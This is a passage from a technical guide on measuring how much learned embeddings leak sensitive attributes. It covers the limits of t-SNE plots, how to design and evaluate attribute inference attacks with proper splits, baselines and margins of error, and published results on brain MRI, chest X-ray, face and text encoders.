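Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that you cannot tell from a plot how strongly the data is clustered. Their Theorem 3 shows that for any set of embeddings divided into groups, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is a second set that has the same possible final t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score equal to the original multiplied by that factor. A possible final plot is an arrangement in which there is no net pull on any point. Corollary 4 adds that for two groups of equal size, a single plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can be a best possible plot for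 data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1.

The researchers also built such a twin for a real dataset of gene measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were practically indistinguishable, although the clusters in the twin were much weaker.

At first sight this is alarming for anyone who uses plots to judge privacy, since it seems that visible clusters could come from an embedding with almost no leak. But adding a constant does not protect anyone. One way to add C to every squared distance is to give each person an extra coordinate of their own, which is √(C/2) for that person and 0 for everyone else. Any two people then differ by √(C/2) in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C. The effect on three kinds of attacker is easy to work out:

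- **A linear boundary.** The original coordinates are still there. A flat boundary that separated the groups before still separates them if it gives the new coordinates a weight of zero.
- **Nearest neighbours.** Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves their order unchanged, so an attacker who copies the attribute of the nearest known people makes the same guesses.
- **Nearest average.** Suppose the attacker averages m labelled people per group. A new person's squared distance to each average grows by C/2 + C/(2m). The increase is the same for both groups, so it cancels and the guesses do not change.

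Suppose two people in the same group are always 1 apart and two people in different groups are always 5 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.8. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.125 and lowers the silhouette to 0.0012. The t-SNE plot and the success of the neighbour and average attacks stay the same, so here the plot is a better guide to the leak than the silhouette. Theorem 3 therefore shows that a plot cannot measure the strength of clustering, but not that a visible cluster can appear without a leak among the people plotted.

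Embeddings with many coordinates of independent noise behave similarly, because the noise adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance. Bergam and colleagues plotted two bell-shaped groups in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension increased, the distances became more uniform, but the plots looked much the same.

### Small changes that alter the whole plot

The same property makes t-SNE very sensitive when all distances are nearly equal, because it discards what they have in common and works from the small differences. Bergam and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that for any two plots t-SNE can produce for some data, however different, there are two sets of embeddings with squared distances as close as one likes, such that one plot is a possible final plot for the first set and the other for the second. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared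 distances by at most 1%, and different changes produced strikingly different plots.

The theorem relies on deliberately chosen changes to the embedding, so it does not show that ordinary rounding or compression would have the same effect. It does mean that if a holder plots a high-dimensional embedding before and after light processing, a difference between the plots does not show that the leak has changed.

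Adding a single point can also hide clusters. In the experiment where one point at the overall mean hid two groups, there were 400 other points in 2,000 dimensions. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two of those points are typically about 63 apart but only about 45 from the mean. The new point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE uses much of each point's probability to pull it towards the middle. The extra point would hardly change what a classifier learns from the other 400. When Bergam and colleagues added 220 such points to real embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, the silhouette of the plot, measured by news topic, fell by half. A database could contain a point like this by accident, for example if the software stores an average vector whenever an input fails.

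t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a t-SNE plot of ordinary size with many points, the gap between one point and all the others cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however far away that point is in the embedding. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. They also plotted financial records for 5,050 users, 50 of whom had committed fraud. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. A holder who colours a t-SNE plot by a rare diagnosis could likewise miss a group that stands out in the embedding.

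### When t-SNE does find the groups

Other theorems guarantee that t-SNE shows groups that are far enough apart. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Separates Well-Separated Clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017) proved the first such result, but only for t-SNE's predecessor and a close variant of t-SNE. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that early exaggeration, the opening phase in which attraction dominates, pulls the points of each cluster together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) pointed out that two clusters can still merge despite this.

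Arora and colleagues call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the plot as either is from a point outside the cluster. They proved that early exaggeration makes every cluster visible, with high probability, if two conditions hold in the learned embedding. Distances within a group must be close to a single value, and people from different groups must be farther apart than that by a margin that grows with the number of points. For bell-shaped groups with a variance of 1 on each of N coordinates, it is enough for the centres to be about N^(1/4) apart, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with N.

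For 512 coordinates, N^(1/4) is 4.76, and the extra factor raises the required separation further. The centres in the running example are only 4.53 apart, so the theorem does not apply. The squared distance between two people is typically 1,024 if they are from the same group and about 1,044 if they are from different groups. The plot hides the groups because the squared distances from one person to the others have a standard deviation of about 55, much larger than the difference of 20 between groups. The near-equality of the distances is not itself a problem, because t-SNE ignores the 1,024 they have in common.

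About 70% of a person's nearest neighbours therefore share their attribute, so the plot could show a gradual shift of colour or look like a single cloud. A reader would not expect from either plot that an attacker can be right 98.8% of the time.

The mismatch grows with the number of noisy coordinates. Suppose the embedding has 4,096 coordinates instead of 512, and the extra ones are pure noise. The standard deviation of the squared distances rises to about 157, and only about 59% of the nearest neighbours share the attribute. The best attack is still 98.8% accurate, because an attacker with enough labelled examples can learn to ignore the extra coordinates. t-SNE doesn't use labels, so it treats all coordinates alike.

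A t-SNE plot can show leakage that a linear probe misses when two groups have the same centre but different spreads. Arora and colleagues studied two bell-shaped groups of this kind, one between 1.5 and 10 times as widely spread as the other. They proved that early exaggeration produces a visible cluster consisting mostly of the tighter group. No flat boundary separates such groups well, so a linear probe can miss the difference. If the plot shows clusters by attribute and the linear probe finds nothing, the holder should try a classifier that can draw curved boundaries.

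Real data often fails to meet the conditions of these theorems. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show at any perplexity they tried. They also found that a plot with a lower KL divergence can show the clusters less well. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) gives examples of the same effect. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence therefore does not guarantee that the plot will show the groups in the data.

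Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, studied the best possible plot rather than the one the software finds. They considered random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are almost equidistant, so all the p_ij are nearly equal. The best plot then needs nearly equal q_ij, and more than three points on a plane can be equally far apart only if they all coincide. They proved that the best plot puts almost all the points in one tiny region. Their proof uses the same σ for every point. The software instead adjusts each point's σ to match the perplexity, which magnifies small differences. At a perplexity of 30, the effect was evident in the finished plot only in an example with 100,000 dimensions.

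This seems to conflict with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, so Li and Mossel tested a case to which both results should apply. They plotted 1,000 random points from the parts of a sphere in 20 dimensions where the first coordinate is above 0.74 or below −0.74. t-SNE drew the two groups as separate clusters, as the guarantee suggests. But when they coloured the points by their second coordinate, they saw no order within either cluster. If a sensitive attribute were the sign of that second coordinate, an attacker could read it straight from the embedding, although the colours on the plot would look mixed.

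### Clear colours with little behind them

When colours match clusters, the embedding may leak the attribute, but the match can also come from chance, repeated images of the same people, or another variable related to the attribute.

Chance matches between clusters and attributes are most likely in small samples. Suppose a plot of ten people has a left and a right cluster, and the attribute is an unrelated coin flip. There is an 11% chance that the colours will match the clusters for at least eight of the ten people, counting either pairing of colours with clusters. An analyst who colours the plot by five unrelated attributes in turn has a 44% chance of at least one such match. With 200 people, a match for at least 80% of them is practically impossible by chance.

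However, a plot of 200 images of ten people can be as misleading as a plot of ten points. If each person's images form one clump, the 11% applies to the clumps. Testing a classifier on other images of the same ten people has the same problem, because it can predict their attributes almost perfectly and still do no better than chance on new people.

If one t-SNE run in five gives a misleading cluster, an analyst who tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. Haridas and Murray studied data with no groups, spread evenly in all directions around a centre. They constructed infinitely many arrangements in which t-SNE's gradient is zero, some of them with clusters that do not exist in the data. The full result rests on two unproved conjectures. An arrangement with zero gradient can also be unstable, and the software would be unlikely to stop at one that is. Still, the result helps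 explain why different starting positions can lead to very different plots.

The colours in a plot can also separate because the sensitive attribute is correlated with the task label. Suppose an encoder for chest X-rays produces an embedding that contains nothing except whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Chest tubes are a common treatment for this condition, so a plot coloured by tube would show one cluster with many tubes and one with few. Within each cluster, patients with and without tubes would be mixed at random. The embedding would help an attacker who does not know the diagnosis guess whether a patient has a tube, but it would add nothing for an attacker who already knows the diagnosis.

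### Checks before believing a plot

1. **Plot each person once.** If there are several images of a person, pick one at random. Otherwise, a few people can produce most of the apparent structure.
2. **Choose the seeds and perplexities in advance.** Look at all the resulting plots and report all of them, including those that show nothing.
3. **Compare the real colours with shuffled ones.** Assign the attribute values to people at random and recolour the same layout. Repeat this 19 times and ask a colleague to pick the real plot out of the 20. If the colours are unrelated to the layout, the colleague will succeed only 5% of the time.
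4. **Colour the layout by the task label and other variables.** If one of them explains the clusters, redraw the plot using only people who share the same value of it.
5. **Draw a PCA plot as well.** It can show extreme points that t-SNE hides. Also look for embeddings that lie unusually close to the overall mean, remove them, and run t-SNE again to see whether the layout changes.
6. **Plant an artificial attribute.** Pick half the people at random and shift their embeddings by a fixed vector. Set its length so that d, calculated with the full covariance matrix, is 2. On bell-shaped groups, a well-informed attacker would then be right 84% of the time. If a new t-SNE plot does not show the planted groups, the absence of visible groups for the real attribute is no evidence against a leak of that size.
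7. **Train classifiers and test them on new people.** Use a linear probe and a small neural network, and keep everyone in the test set out of training. Do this even if the plot looks completely mixed. If the plot and the classifiers disagree, rely on the classifiers' results.

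## Running an attribute inference attack as a test

The holder of a set of embeddings can measure how much they reveal about a sensitive attribute by attacking them. Unlike most real attackers, the holder usually knows the attribute for many people in the collection. The holder decides what the attacker is assumed to have and splits the people into separate groups for training and testing. They then train several attack models with different amounts of auxiliary data and report the strongest result on the test group, with a margin of error.

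### Deciding what the attacker has

Attack results mean little unless the holder states who the imagined attacker is. Three things matter most:

- **The encoder.** The attack needs only what Song and Raghunathan call black-box access, the ability to embed inputs without seeing the encoder's weights. Many encoders are public, so the holder should assume at least this much.
- **The labelled people.** The holder should state how many there are and which population they come from.
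- **Other records of the same people.** An attacker who has another labelled scan of a patient can match the two scans and look up the attribute. The sex inference attack of Bajar and colleagues works without any such match.

Song and Raghunathan gave their attackers few labelled examples because they considered the task ordinary supervised learning when labels are plentiful. Embeddings also help most when labels are scarce. With a contrastive sentence encoder, their attack was 1.5 to 3 times as good at telling hundreds of authors apart as earlier methods based on writing style or other kinds of embeddings. But a holder of embeddings should also test attackers with plentiful labels, because someone with 10,000 labelled faces still needs the next person's embedding to infer that person's attribute.

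### Splitting by person

As with the brain scans, the holder must keep all of a test person's images out of the attack's training data. Suppose each person has ten photographs, and the software puts each one in the training set with 80% probability. For any test photograph, the chance that the person's other nine are also in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. An attack that copies the label of the most similar training face would then do very well, even if each person's label were set by a coin flip.

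The same person can also appear in two collections. Öztürk and colleagues trained their attackers on one face collection and tested them on two others. They excluded 552 people from one test collection and four from the other because they shared a name with someone in the training data. In the collection that includes video, they tested on only ten face crops per person so people with many frames would not dominate the result.

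It also helps to keep a third group for choosing settings, because if a holder tries 20 settings on the test set and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. *AccretionLink* (2026), a study of inferring income, education, age and relationship status from online comments, used 300 invented profiles. Of the 261 with at least eight distinct comments, it assigned 157 to training, 52 to calibration and 52 to testing, and the researchers opened the test set only once.

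### Why accuracy on the training data means nothing

Suppose the attacker trains a linear probe on 200 people with embeddings of 512 numbers. The attacker wants weights w and a constant b such that

w · zᵢ + b = +1 for every woman and −1 for every man

These are 200 equations in 513 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning they do not line up in some special way, there is a solution for any choice of signs on the right-hand side. A flat boundary can therefore split the 200 people perfectly by sex, by blood type or by randomly assigned labels. Even with 1,026 people, such a boundary exists for exactly half of the ways to divide them into two groups.

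Simpler attacks have the same problem. In the example with 512 coordinates, the attacker averages the embeddings of 100 people per group, so each of those people's embeddings pulls their group's average slightly towards itself.

| | Accuracy on the 200 training people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute has no effect on the embedding | 94% | 50% |
| The group centres are 4.53 apart | 99.7% | 97% |

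The training scores look alike, although one embedding reveals nothing and the other reveals almost everything.

### Training several attackers

Each kind of classifier can miss leaks that another finds. A linear probe adds up weak signals from many coordinates, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds small local groups, and a small neural network can draw curved boundaries. The holder should train at least these three. Öztürk and colleagues used all three and a support vector classifier with curved boundaries.

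A flexible attacker can also fail because of a poor setup. In one test, Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep neural network that assigned every face to the larger gender group. They then standardised the inputs by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and gave errors on the smaller group more weight during training.

The holder should report the strongest attacker because success and failure are not equally informative. Öztürk and colleagues express this as a bound. Let H be the uncertainty about the attribute before the attack, in bits, and let L be the attacker's average log loss on new people, which is −log₂ of the probability that the attacker gave to the right answer. Then

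information about the attribute in the embedding ≥ H − L

When the two sexes are equally common, H is 1 bit. If an attacker's log loss is 0.6 bits, the embedding contains at least 0.4 bits of information about sex. An attacker that assigns each sex a 50% probability for everyone has a log loss of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of 0 bits, and that holds for any embedding. Each attacker gives a lower bound, so the highest bound is the best one.

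### Varying the auxiliary data

The holder should train each attacker on several amounts of data, such as 5, 10, 50 and 500 labelled people per group, and repeat the small sizes with different random people, because a few unusual people can change the result. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, an attacker with more data would be more accurate than the one tested. If accuracy has levelled off, more data of the same kind would improve that type of classifier little, though a neural network may overtake a simpler attacker as the data grows.

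An attack model trained on one hospital's scans may also do worse on another's because the scanners differ. The holder can measure this effect by training some attack models on data from people in the target collection and others on data from people elsewhere.

### Putting a margin on the result

An attack that guesses at random on 200 held-out people will seldom be right exactly half the time. The standard error of its accuracy is

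√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 points. In roughly 95% of such tests the result falls within two standard errors, between 43% and 57%. A score of 54% is therefore weak evidence of a leak. To bring the standard error down to one point, the holder needs 2,500 people.

Two features of real data widen the margin:

- **Rare groups.** If 15 of the 200 patients have a chest tube, the balanced accuracy of a random guesser has a standard error of 6.7 points, because half of the score depends on those 15 people.
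- **Repeated images.** Ten photographs each of 200 people make 2,000 test images, which suggests a standard error of 1.1 points. But if the attack tends to get all of a person's photographs right or all of them wrong, the figure stays close to 3.5.

Reporting the strongest attacker's score biases the result upwards. If three attackers guess independently on 200 people, the best will score 53% on average, and with 20 attackers, the best will average about 56.6%. For this reason, Öztürk and colleagues count a gender accuracy of up to 52.5% as near chance. The holder can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attacker on the calibration group and reporting only its score on the test group.

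A more general check is to shuffle the attribute values among people, giving all of a person's images the same value, and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of the strongest attacker. If the embeddings held no information about the attribute, the real result would be higher than all of 99 shuffled ones at most 1% of the time.

### One face collection and two opposite results

Two studies trained encoders to predict gender from the UTKFace photographs and then tried to infer race. Song and Shmatikov reached an accuracy of 62.18%, far above the 42.52% for always naming the most common race. The attack of He and Zhang on their supervised encoder reached 42.2%, and the constant answer would have scored 42.1%. The studies differ in many ways:

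| | The attack that reached 62.18% | The attack that reached 42.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 50 × 50 pixels | 96 × 96 pixels |
| Encoder | small network with three convolutional layers | ResNet-18 |
| Length of embedding | 64 | 512 |
| Images used to train the encoder | about 18,000 | fewer than 6,000 |
| Passes through those images | 30 | 100 |
| Gender accuracy | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Data for the attack | equal to half the encoder's training set | the encoder's own training images |
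| Attack network | two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units | three layers, with 128 hidden units |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | SGD, 0.01 |
| Passes through the attack data | 50 | 100 |

The attack that reached 42.2% may have predicted the most common race almost every time. Its result differs from the baseline by about six faces out of nearly 6,000. The published figures don't show which of at least three possible explanations is right.

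An attribute inference attack can fail because the attack network learned too slowly. SGD, the simplest training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of the input it multiplies. If an encoder places women and men far apart, the race differences within each gender may be much smaller, and SGD may barely use them. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, so it works better with small signals. Standardising the inputs would help either method.

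Another possibility is that the attack trained on misleading examples. The ResNet-18 encoder went through its training photographs 100 times and may have learned them much more closely than new faces, so what the attack learned from their embeddings might fail on new people. An attacker with labelled photographs that the encoder was not trained on would not have this problem.

It is also possible that the larger encoder really did keep less information about race.

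He and Zhang's other experiments narrow this down only a little. The same attack reached 70.1% on a contrastive encoder, so the procedure can work. Giving the attack less data made little difference against the supervised encoders, and deeper attack networks mostly did no better. But none of these variations changed the optimiser or the source of the attack data.

A null result like this one can show that a particular attack gains almost nothing. With nearly 6,000 test faces the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the true gain of that attack is unlikely to be more than 1.5 points. It cannot show that a different attack would fail. Before trusting a null result, the holder can do the following:

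1. Count how often the attack gives each answer. If it nearly always gives the same one, it has probably failed to train.
2. Use the same attack to predict something that the embedding certainly contains, such as the task label.
3. Plant an artificial attribute of known strength, as in the checks for plots, and see whether the attack finds it.
4. Repeat the attack with standardised inputs, another optimiser and data that the encoder has not seen.

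The higher figure has limits too. It shows that one small network leaked race, and other gender classifiers may leak more or less.

### Five encoders for brain scans

Bajar and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their 2026 study of brain MRI. They used scans from OASIS-2 (150 patients) and MIRIAD (69 patients), and none of the encoders had been trained on either collection. Besides predicting sex, they tested re-identification by checking whether the scan most similar to a given scan came from the same patient. The table gives balanced accuracy for sex and the success rate for re-identification. Random guessing would re-identify the patient about 0.7% of the time on OASIS-2 and 1.4% on MIRIAD.

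| Encoder | What it was trained on | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD | Same patient, OASIS-2 | Same patient, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-MRI-SSL | brain scans | 90.9% | 95.5% | 57.6% | 97.3% |
| SAM-Med3D | outlining organs in medical scans | 86.3% | 88.5% | 13.9% | 77.5% |
| DINO-ViT | everyday photographs | 78.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | brain scans | 70.1% | 77.9% | 66.5% | 97.1% |
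| AnatCL | brain scans, with anatomy and age as guides | 67.7% | 69.5% | 92.1% | 99.4% |

AnatCL made patients easiest to re-identify but revealed the least about their sex. SAM-Med3D made them hardest to re-identify but revealed the second most about their sex. A data holder who tested only re-identification would have picked SAM-Med3D as the safest encoder and released embeddings that reveal sex in nearly nine cases out of ten.

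The preparation of the scans may explain part of this. AnatCL uses maps of grey matter from brains warped to a common shape, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR uses scans with the skull removed and a simpler alignment, and SAM-Med3D uses no special preparation for brains. Among these three, sex is easier to predict when the preparation is lighter, perhaps because head size, which differs between men and women on average, is then preserved. Re-identification gets harder as the preparation gets lighter, on both collections. Three encoders are too few to confirm the pattern, and they also differ in design and training data.

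The small number of patients limits the precision. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on all of a patient's scans together, the standard error on MIRIAD is about 5.5 points for AnatCL and 2.5 points for Brain-MRI-SSL. The 26-point gap between those two is too large to be chance, but the 8-point gap between AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR could be.

All the sex figures come from random forest attackers. Each split in a forest's decision trees uses a single coordinate, so a forest detects signals concentrated in a few coordinates better than signals spread over hundreds, as in the 512-coordinate example. AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR both produce 512 numbers per scan, and a linear probe might recover more information about sex from them than the forest did.

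### Attackers without labelled examples

Some attackers have only a list of possible answers. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies large language models whose layers run on several computers belonging to different parties. Each computer passes on one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The attacker runs some of the layers correctly but tries to learn what the user wrote. They have a list of candidate words, such as ten drug names, and query the model a few times to get the vectors of those words at the right layer.

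The attack has four steps:

1. Collect the vectors of all the tokens in the user's text.
2. Remove the strongest directions that the vectors share, until the remaining variation spreads over enough directions. Otherwise a few directions dominate, and unrelated words look almost identical. The measure of spread is the same formula as K_a in the few-shot calculation.
3. Compare each candidate with every stretch of the text that has the same number of tokens. The models split "Amoxicillin" into "Am", "oxic" and "illin", for example, so the attack averages the vectors three at a time.
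4. Choose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to any stretch.

Lyu and colleagues tested three models on prescription records, airline reviews and court judgments. The prescription test used ten drug names with 100 records each, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The attack's best accuracy was 99.7% for the drug, 98.0% for the reviewer's country and 98.6% for the legal article in the judgments. Without step 2, accuracy for the drug fell from 99.7% to 10.2%.

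The result also depends on which layers the attacker tests. On Qwen3, the attack inferred the reviewer's country with 80.8% accuracy at layer 6, 23.2% at layer 18 and 82.8% at layer 30.

This attack is closer to searching an encoded text for a word than to inferring something the person never mentioned. The attacker needs a short list that contains the right answer, and sees a vector for every token rather than one embedding for the whole text. The experiments do not show that a similar method could find a patient's sex in a scan, which may contain nothing like a word to match.

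### Attackers without the encoder

A thief who copies a vector database may not know which encoder produced it. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from an unknown text encoder into the space of an encoder the attacker can run. The attacker needs no text embedded by both encoders, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack on image embeddings needed at least one image embedded by both.

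vec2vec trains a neural network on two sets of embeddings of different texts, one set from each encoder. The training has four goals:

- The translated vectors should look like real ones. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that passes through the translator but stays in its own space should come out unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
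- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

When Jha and colleagues left out either of the last two goals for one pair of encoders, the share of vectors whose translation was closest to the right target fell from 91% to about zero.

They trained on a million vectors of Wikipedia text from each encoder. For new Wikipedia text, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was correct 82% to 100% of the time across 20 encoder pairings. For medical records, it was correct only 1% to 60% of the time when the two encoders had different underlying architectures.

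The attribute inference attack compared each translated vector with the embedded names of possible attributes in the known space. With 19 topics for tweets, the closest name was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. The same method did about as well with the correct encoder (24% to 34%), so it is weak even without translation.

The medical test used 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest applied to the patient. Translating the stolen vectors between different architectures gave a success rate of 9% to 36%, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with the correct encoder. A record with many diagnoses is easier to match, so a success does not mean the attacker learned much about the patient.

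When the encoders shared an architecture, the attack worked better on the stolen vectors without translation in all six medical comparisons. For one pair, it succeeded on 98% of records without translation and 90% with it. An attacker can therefore sometimes use one encoder in place of a closely related one without translating the vectors.

The experiment also made the attacker's task easier than it would be in a real theft. The translator learned from a million Wikipedia vectors produced by the supposedly unknown encoder. Someone who stole only a hospital's database would have to train on the hospital's own vectors, and would need their own text resembling medical records. The number of vectors also matters. In one pairing, the right candidate was nearest in 81% of cases with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but in only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept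 the best of several runs.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed some of these obstacles by replacing the neural network with a linear map. The method sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. It then finds the rotation that aligns the two spaces and refines it repeatedly. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, it matched 96% to 100% of held-out texts correctly. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

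Dar tested only matching, on one kind of text, and did not try to infer attributes. But an attacker who can translate the vectors accurately could embed labelled examples with their own encoder and train an ordinary attack classifier on them. This should work better than comparing vectors with attribute names. A holder of embeddings should therefore not rely on keeping the encoder secret, at least for large text databases.

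## Separating leakage from what could be guessed without the embedding

Part of an attack's success may come from things the attacker could have guessed without the embedding. Among the chest X-rays that He and colleagues used, 1,253 of the 1,423 with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 1,943 of the 17,814 without a tube. Ranking the images by diagnosis alone, with the collapsed lungs first, gives an AUROC of 0.886 for detecting tubes. Even an attack on the embeddings that scored 0.88 might therefore have detected only the diagnosis.

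A low score can mislead too. If the attack scores 0.80, an attacker who knows the diagnosis may still learn from the embeddings which patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. The holder therefore needs to compare the attack with guesses made without the embedding. The weakest method always guesses the most common value. Stronger methods use other facts about the person or the raw input.

### Guessing from other known facts

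Imputation means guessing the attribute from other known facts, without the embedding. The attacker learns Pr[t | other facts] from auxiliary data and picks the most probable value t.

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much of a successful attack is imputation, meaning guessing the missing attribute from the others without using the model. Their attacker can query a trained model and knows everything about a person except one attribute. The attacker enters the person's record once with each possible value and checks which value makes the model most confident in the known outcome. The most accurate attack multiplied this confidence by the probability that imputation assigned to the value. The table shows how often each method was right.

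| Data and attribute | Most common value | Imputation | Imputation and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, gender | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| US census, race | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Texas hospitals, gender | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Texas hospitals, ethnicity | 72% | 72% | 74% |

Jayaraman and Evans concluded that attacks of this kind pose little risk beyond imputation. The five-point gain for gender in the census data is larger than the variation between runs, but most other gains are small. Two attacks that used only the model's output got race right for 6% of people, far below the 78% achieved by always guessing the most common race.

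These imputing attackers had plenty of data. Jayaraman and Evans also gave attackers fewer records and asked them to find Hispanic patients among 10,000 hospital records. They scored each attacker's 100 most confident guesses. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random guesses would be right about 28% of the time.

| Records the attacker can learn from | Imputation | Imputation and the model's internal activations |
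|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

The attack in the last column enters "Hispanic" for each patient and reads the ten neurons in the network that respond most differently depending on whether that value is true. Using the network barely raises the success rate with 5,000 records but doubles it with 50.

An embedding also consists of a network's internal activations, so it probably helps attackers most when they know little about the population. The comparison is not exact, because these attackers saw the activations for a guessed value, while someone with a stolen embedding sees the activations for the person's real data. Either way, the holder should train the imputing attacker on the same labelled people as the attack. A baseline trained on 50,000 records would make the leak look small even if the likely attacker has only 50 records.

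### The highest score that the task label allows

When someone releases embeddings for a particular task, the recipient is supposed to learn the task label. He et al. calculated the best AUROC anyone can get for a sensitive attribute from that label alone.

Suppose 80% of women and 30% of men carry the task label, and the attacker ranks people with the label above people without it. The AUROC is the chance that a random woman ranks above a random man:

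- The woman has the label and the man does not in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. The attacker ranks these correctly.
- Both have it or neither does in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of pairs. These are ties and count half.
- The man has it and the woman does not in the remaining 6%. The attacker ranks these wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. In general,

ceiling AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the two shares, here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The formula uses the absolute value because an attacker can reverse the ranking if the label is rarer among women. In the X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one show a collapsed lung, so β is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

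He and colleagues proved that no attack can beat the ceiling if the embedding reveals nothing about the attribute among people with the same label. Any attacker then ranks half of the pairs who share a label correctly. For the other pairs, the best strategy is to rank the person with the label first, as the label-only attacker already does. A score clearly above the ceiling therefore means that the embedding reveals something about the attribute beyond the label. On embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the attack reached 0.934.

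A score below the ceiling does not rule out leakage beyond what the label gives away. In the example with 80% and 30%, the label alone gives 0.75. An attack could score 0.72 on an embedding that contains no trace of the task label, only a weak signal of sex that is equally strong among people with and without the label. The whole 0.72 would then come from that signal. The table compares this embedding with one that contains only the label. The last figure in the table assumes that the signal has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every group.

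| What the embedding contains | Embedding alone | Embedding, among people with the same label | Embedding and label together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task label | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Only a weak signal of sex | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Only the embedding with the lower score leaks. An attack that uses the embedding alone can even score 0.5 when the embedding and the task label together reveal the attribute completely. Suppose the task label and the attribute are two independent coin flips, and the embedding records only whether they match. Neither the embedding nor the label alone helps predict the attribute, but together they determine it.

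### Measuring leakage within each label

Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about the attribute among people who share the same task label. He and colleagues measure it with a conditional AUROC. They train an attacker on the embedding together with the label, and then score it separately for people with and without the label:

conditional AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₀A₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

A₁ is the AUROC among people with the label, and n₁ is the number of pairs of these people in which one has the attribute and the other does not. A₀ and n₀ are the same quantities for people without the label. The attacker receives the label even if the holder does not plan to release it, so the test doesn't underestimate what a well-informed recipient could do.

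The conditional AUROC on the RAD-DINO embeddings was 0.870, which means that when two X-rays had the same diagnosis but only one showed a tube, the attack ranked the one with the tube higher 87% of the time. A linear attacker reached 0.822.

The ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to the conditional AUROC because it compares every X-ray with a tube to every X-ray without one, and only 20% of those pairs share a diagnosis. The attack's results on the other 80% depend mostly on how well the embedding shows the diagnosis. After He and colleagues applied an erasure method, the attack that wasn't given the diagnosis had an ordinary AUROC of 0.804, well under the ceiling, but the conditional AUROC was still 0.771.

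The holder should report A₁ and A₀ separately, because averaging over the two labels can hide a strong leak under one of them. The average is also imprecise. Only 170 images show a tube but no collapsed lung, yet the pairs they form make up 53% of the weight, because they are compared with so many images that show neither. Each test group contained only 34 of the 170, so this half of the score is imprecise. Even a conditional AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove safety, because another attacker might do better.

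Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, make a similar comparison using accuracy. They call what the task label reveals about an attribute its fundamental leakage. One attacker guesses from the label alone, and another also sees the embedding. The leak beyond the label is

gain = log₂ (accuracy with embedding and label / accuracy with label alone)

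If the accuracies are 75% and 60%, the gain is log₂ 1.25 = 0.32. This measure can miss leaks of rare attributes. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, about 1% show a tube. If the embedding raises one patient's chance from 1% to 20%, the most accurate guess is still "no tube", so the gain is zero even though the attacker has learned a lot.

Stadler and colleagues proved that a useful embedding must leak more than the label if every input could have any label with nonzero probability. If the embedding improves task accuracy by some factor over always guessing the most common label, then for at least one attribute, an attacker who sees the embedding does better than one who sees only the label by at least that factor. The theorem does not identify this attribute, which could be an artificial property that nobody would want to know, so it does not show that sex or ethnicity must leak.

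They also tested the idea on photographs with 12 labelled attributes, training a network on one attribute at a time. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked with a larger gain than the network's gain on its own task. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiling helped the attacker tell who was White.

### A classifier on the raw input

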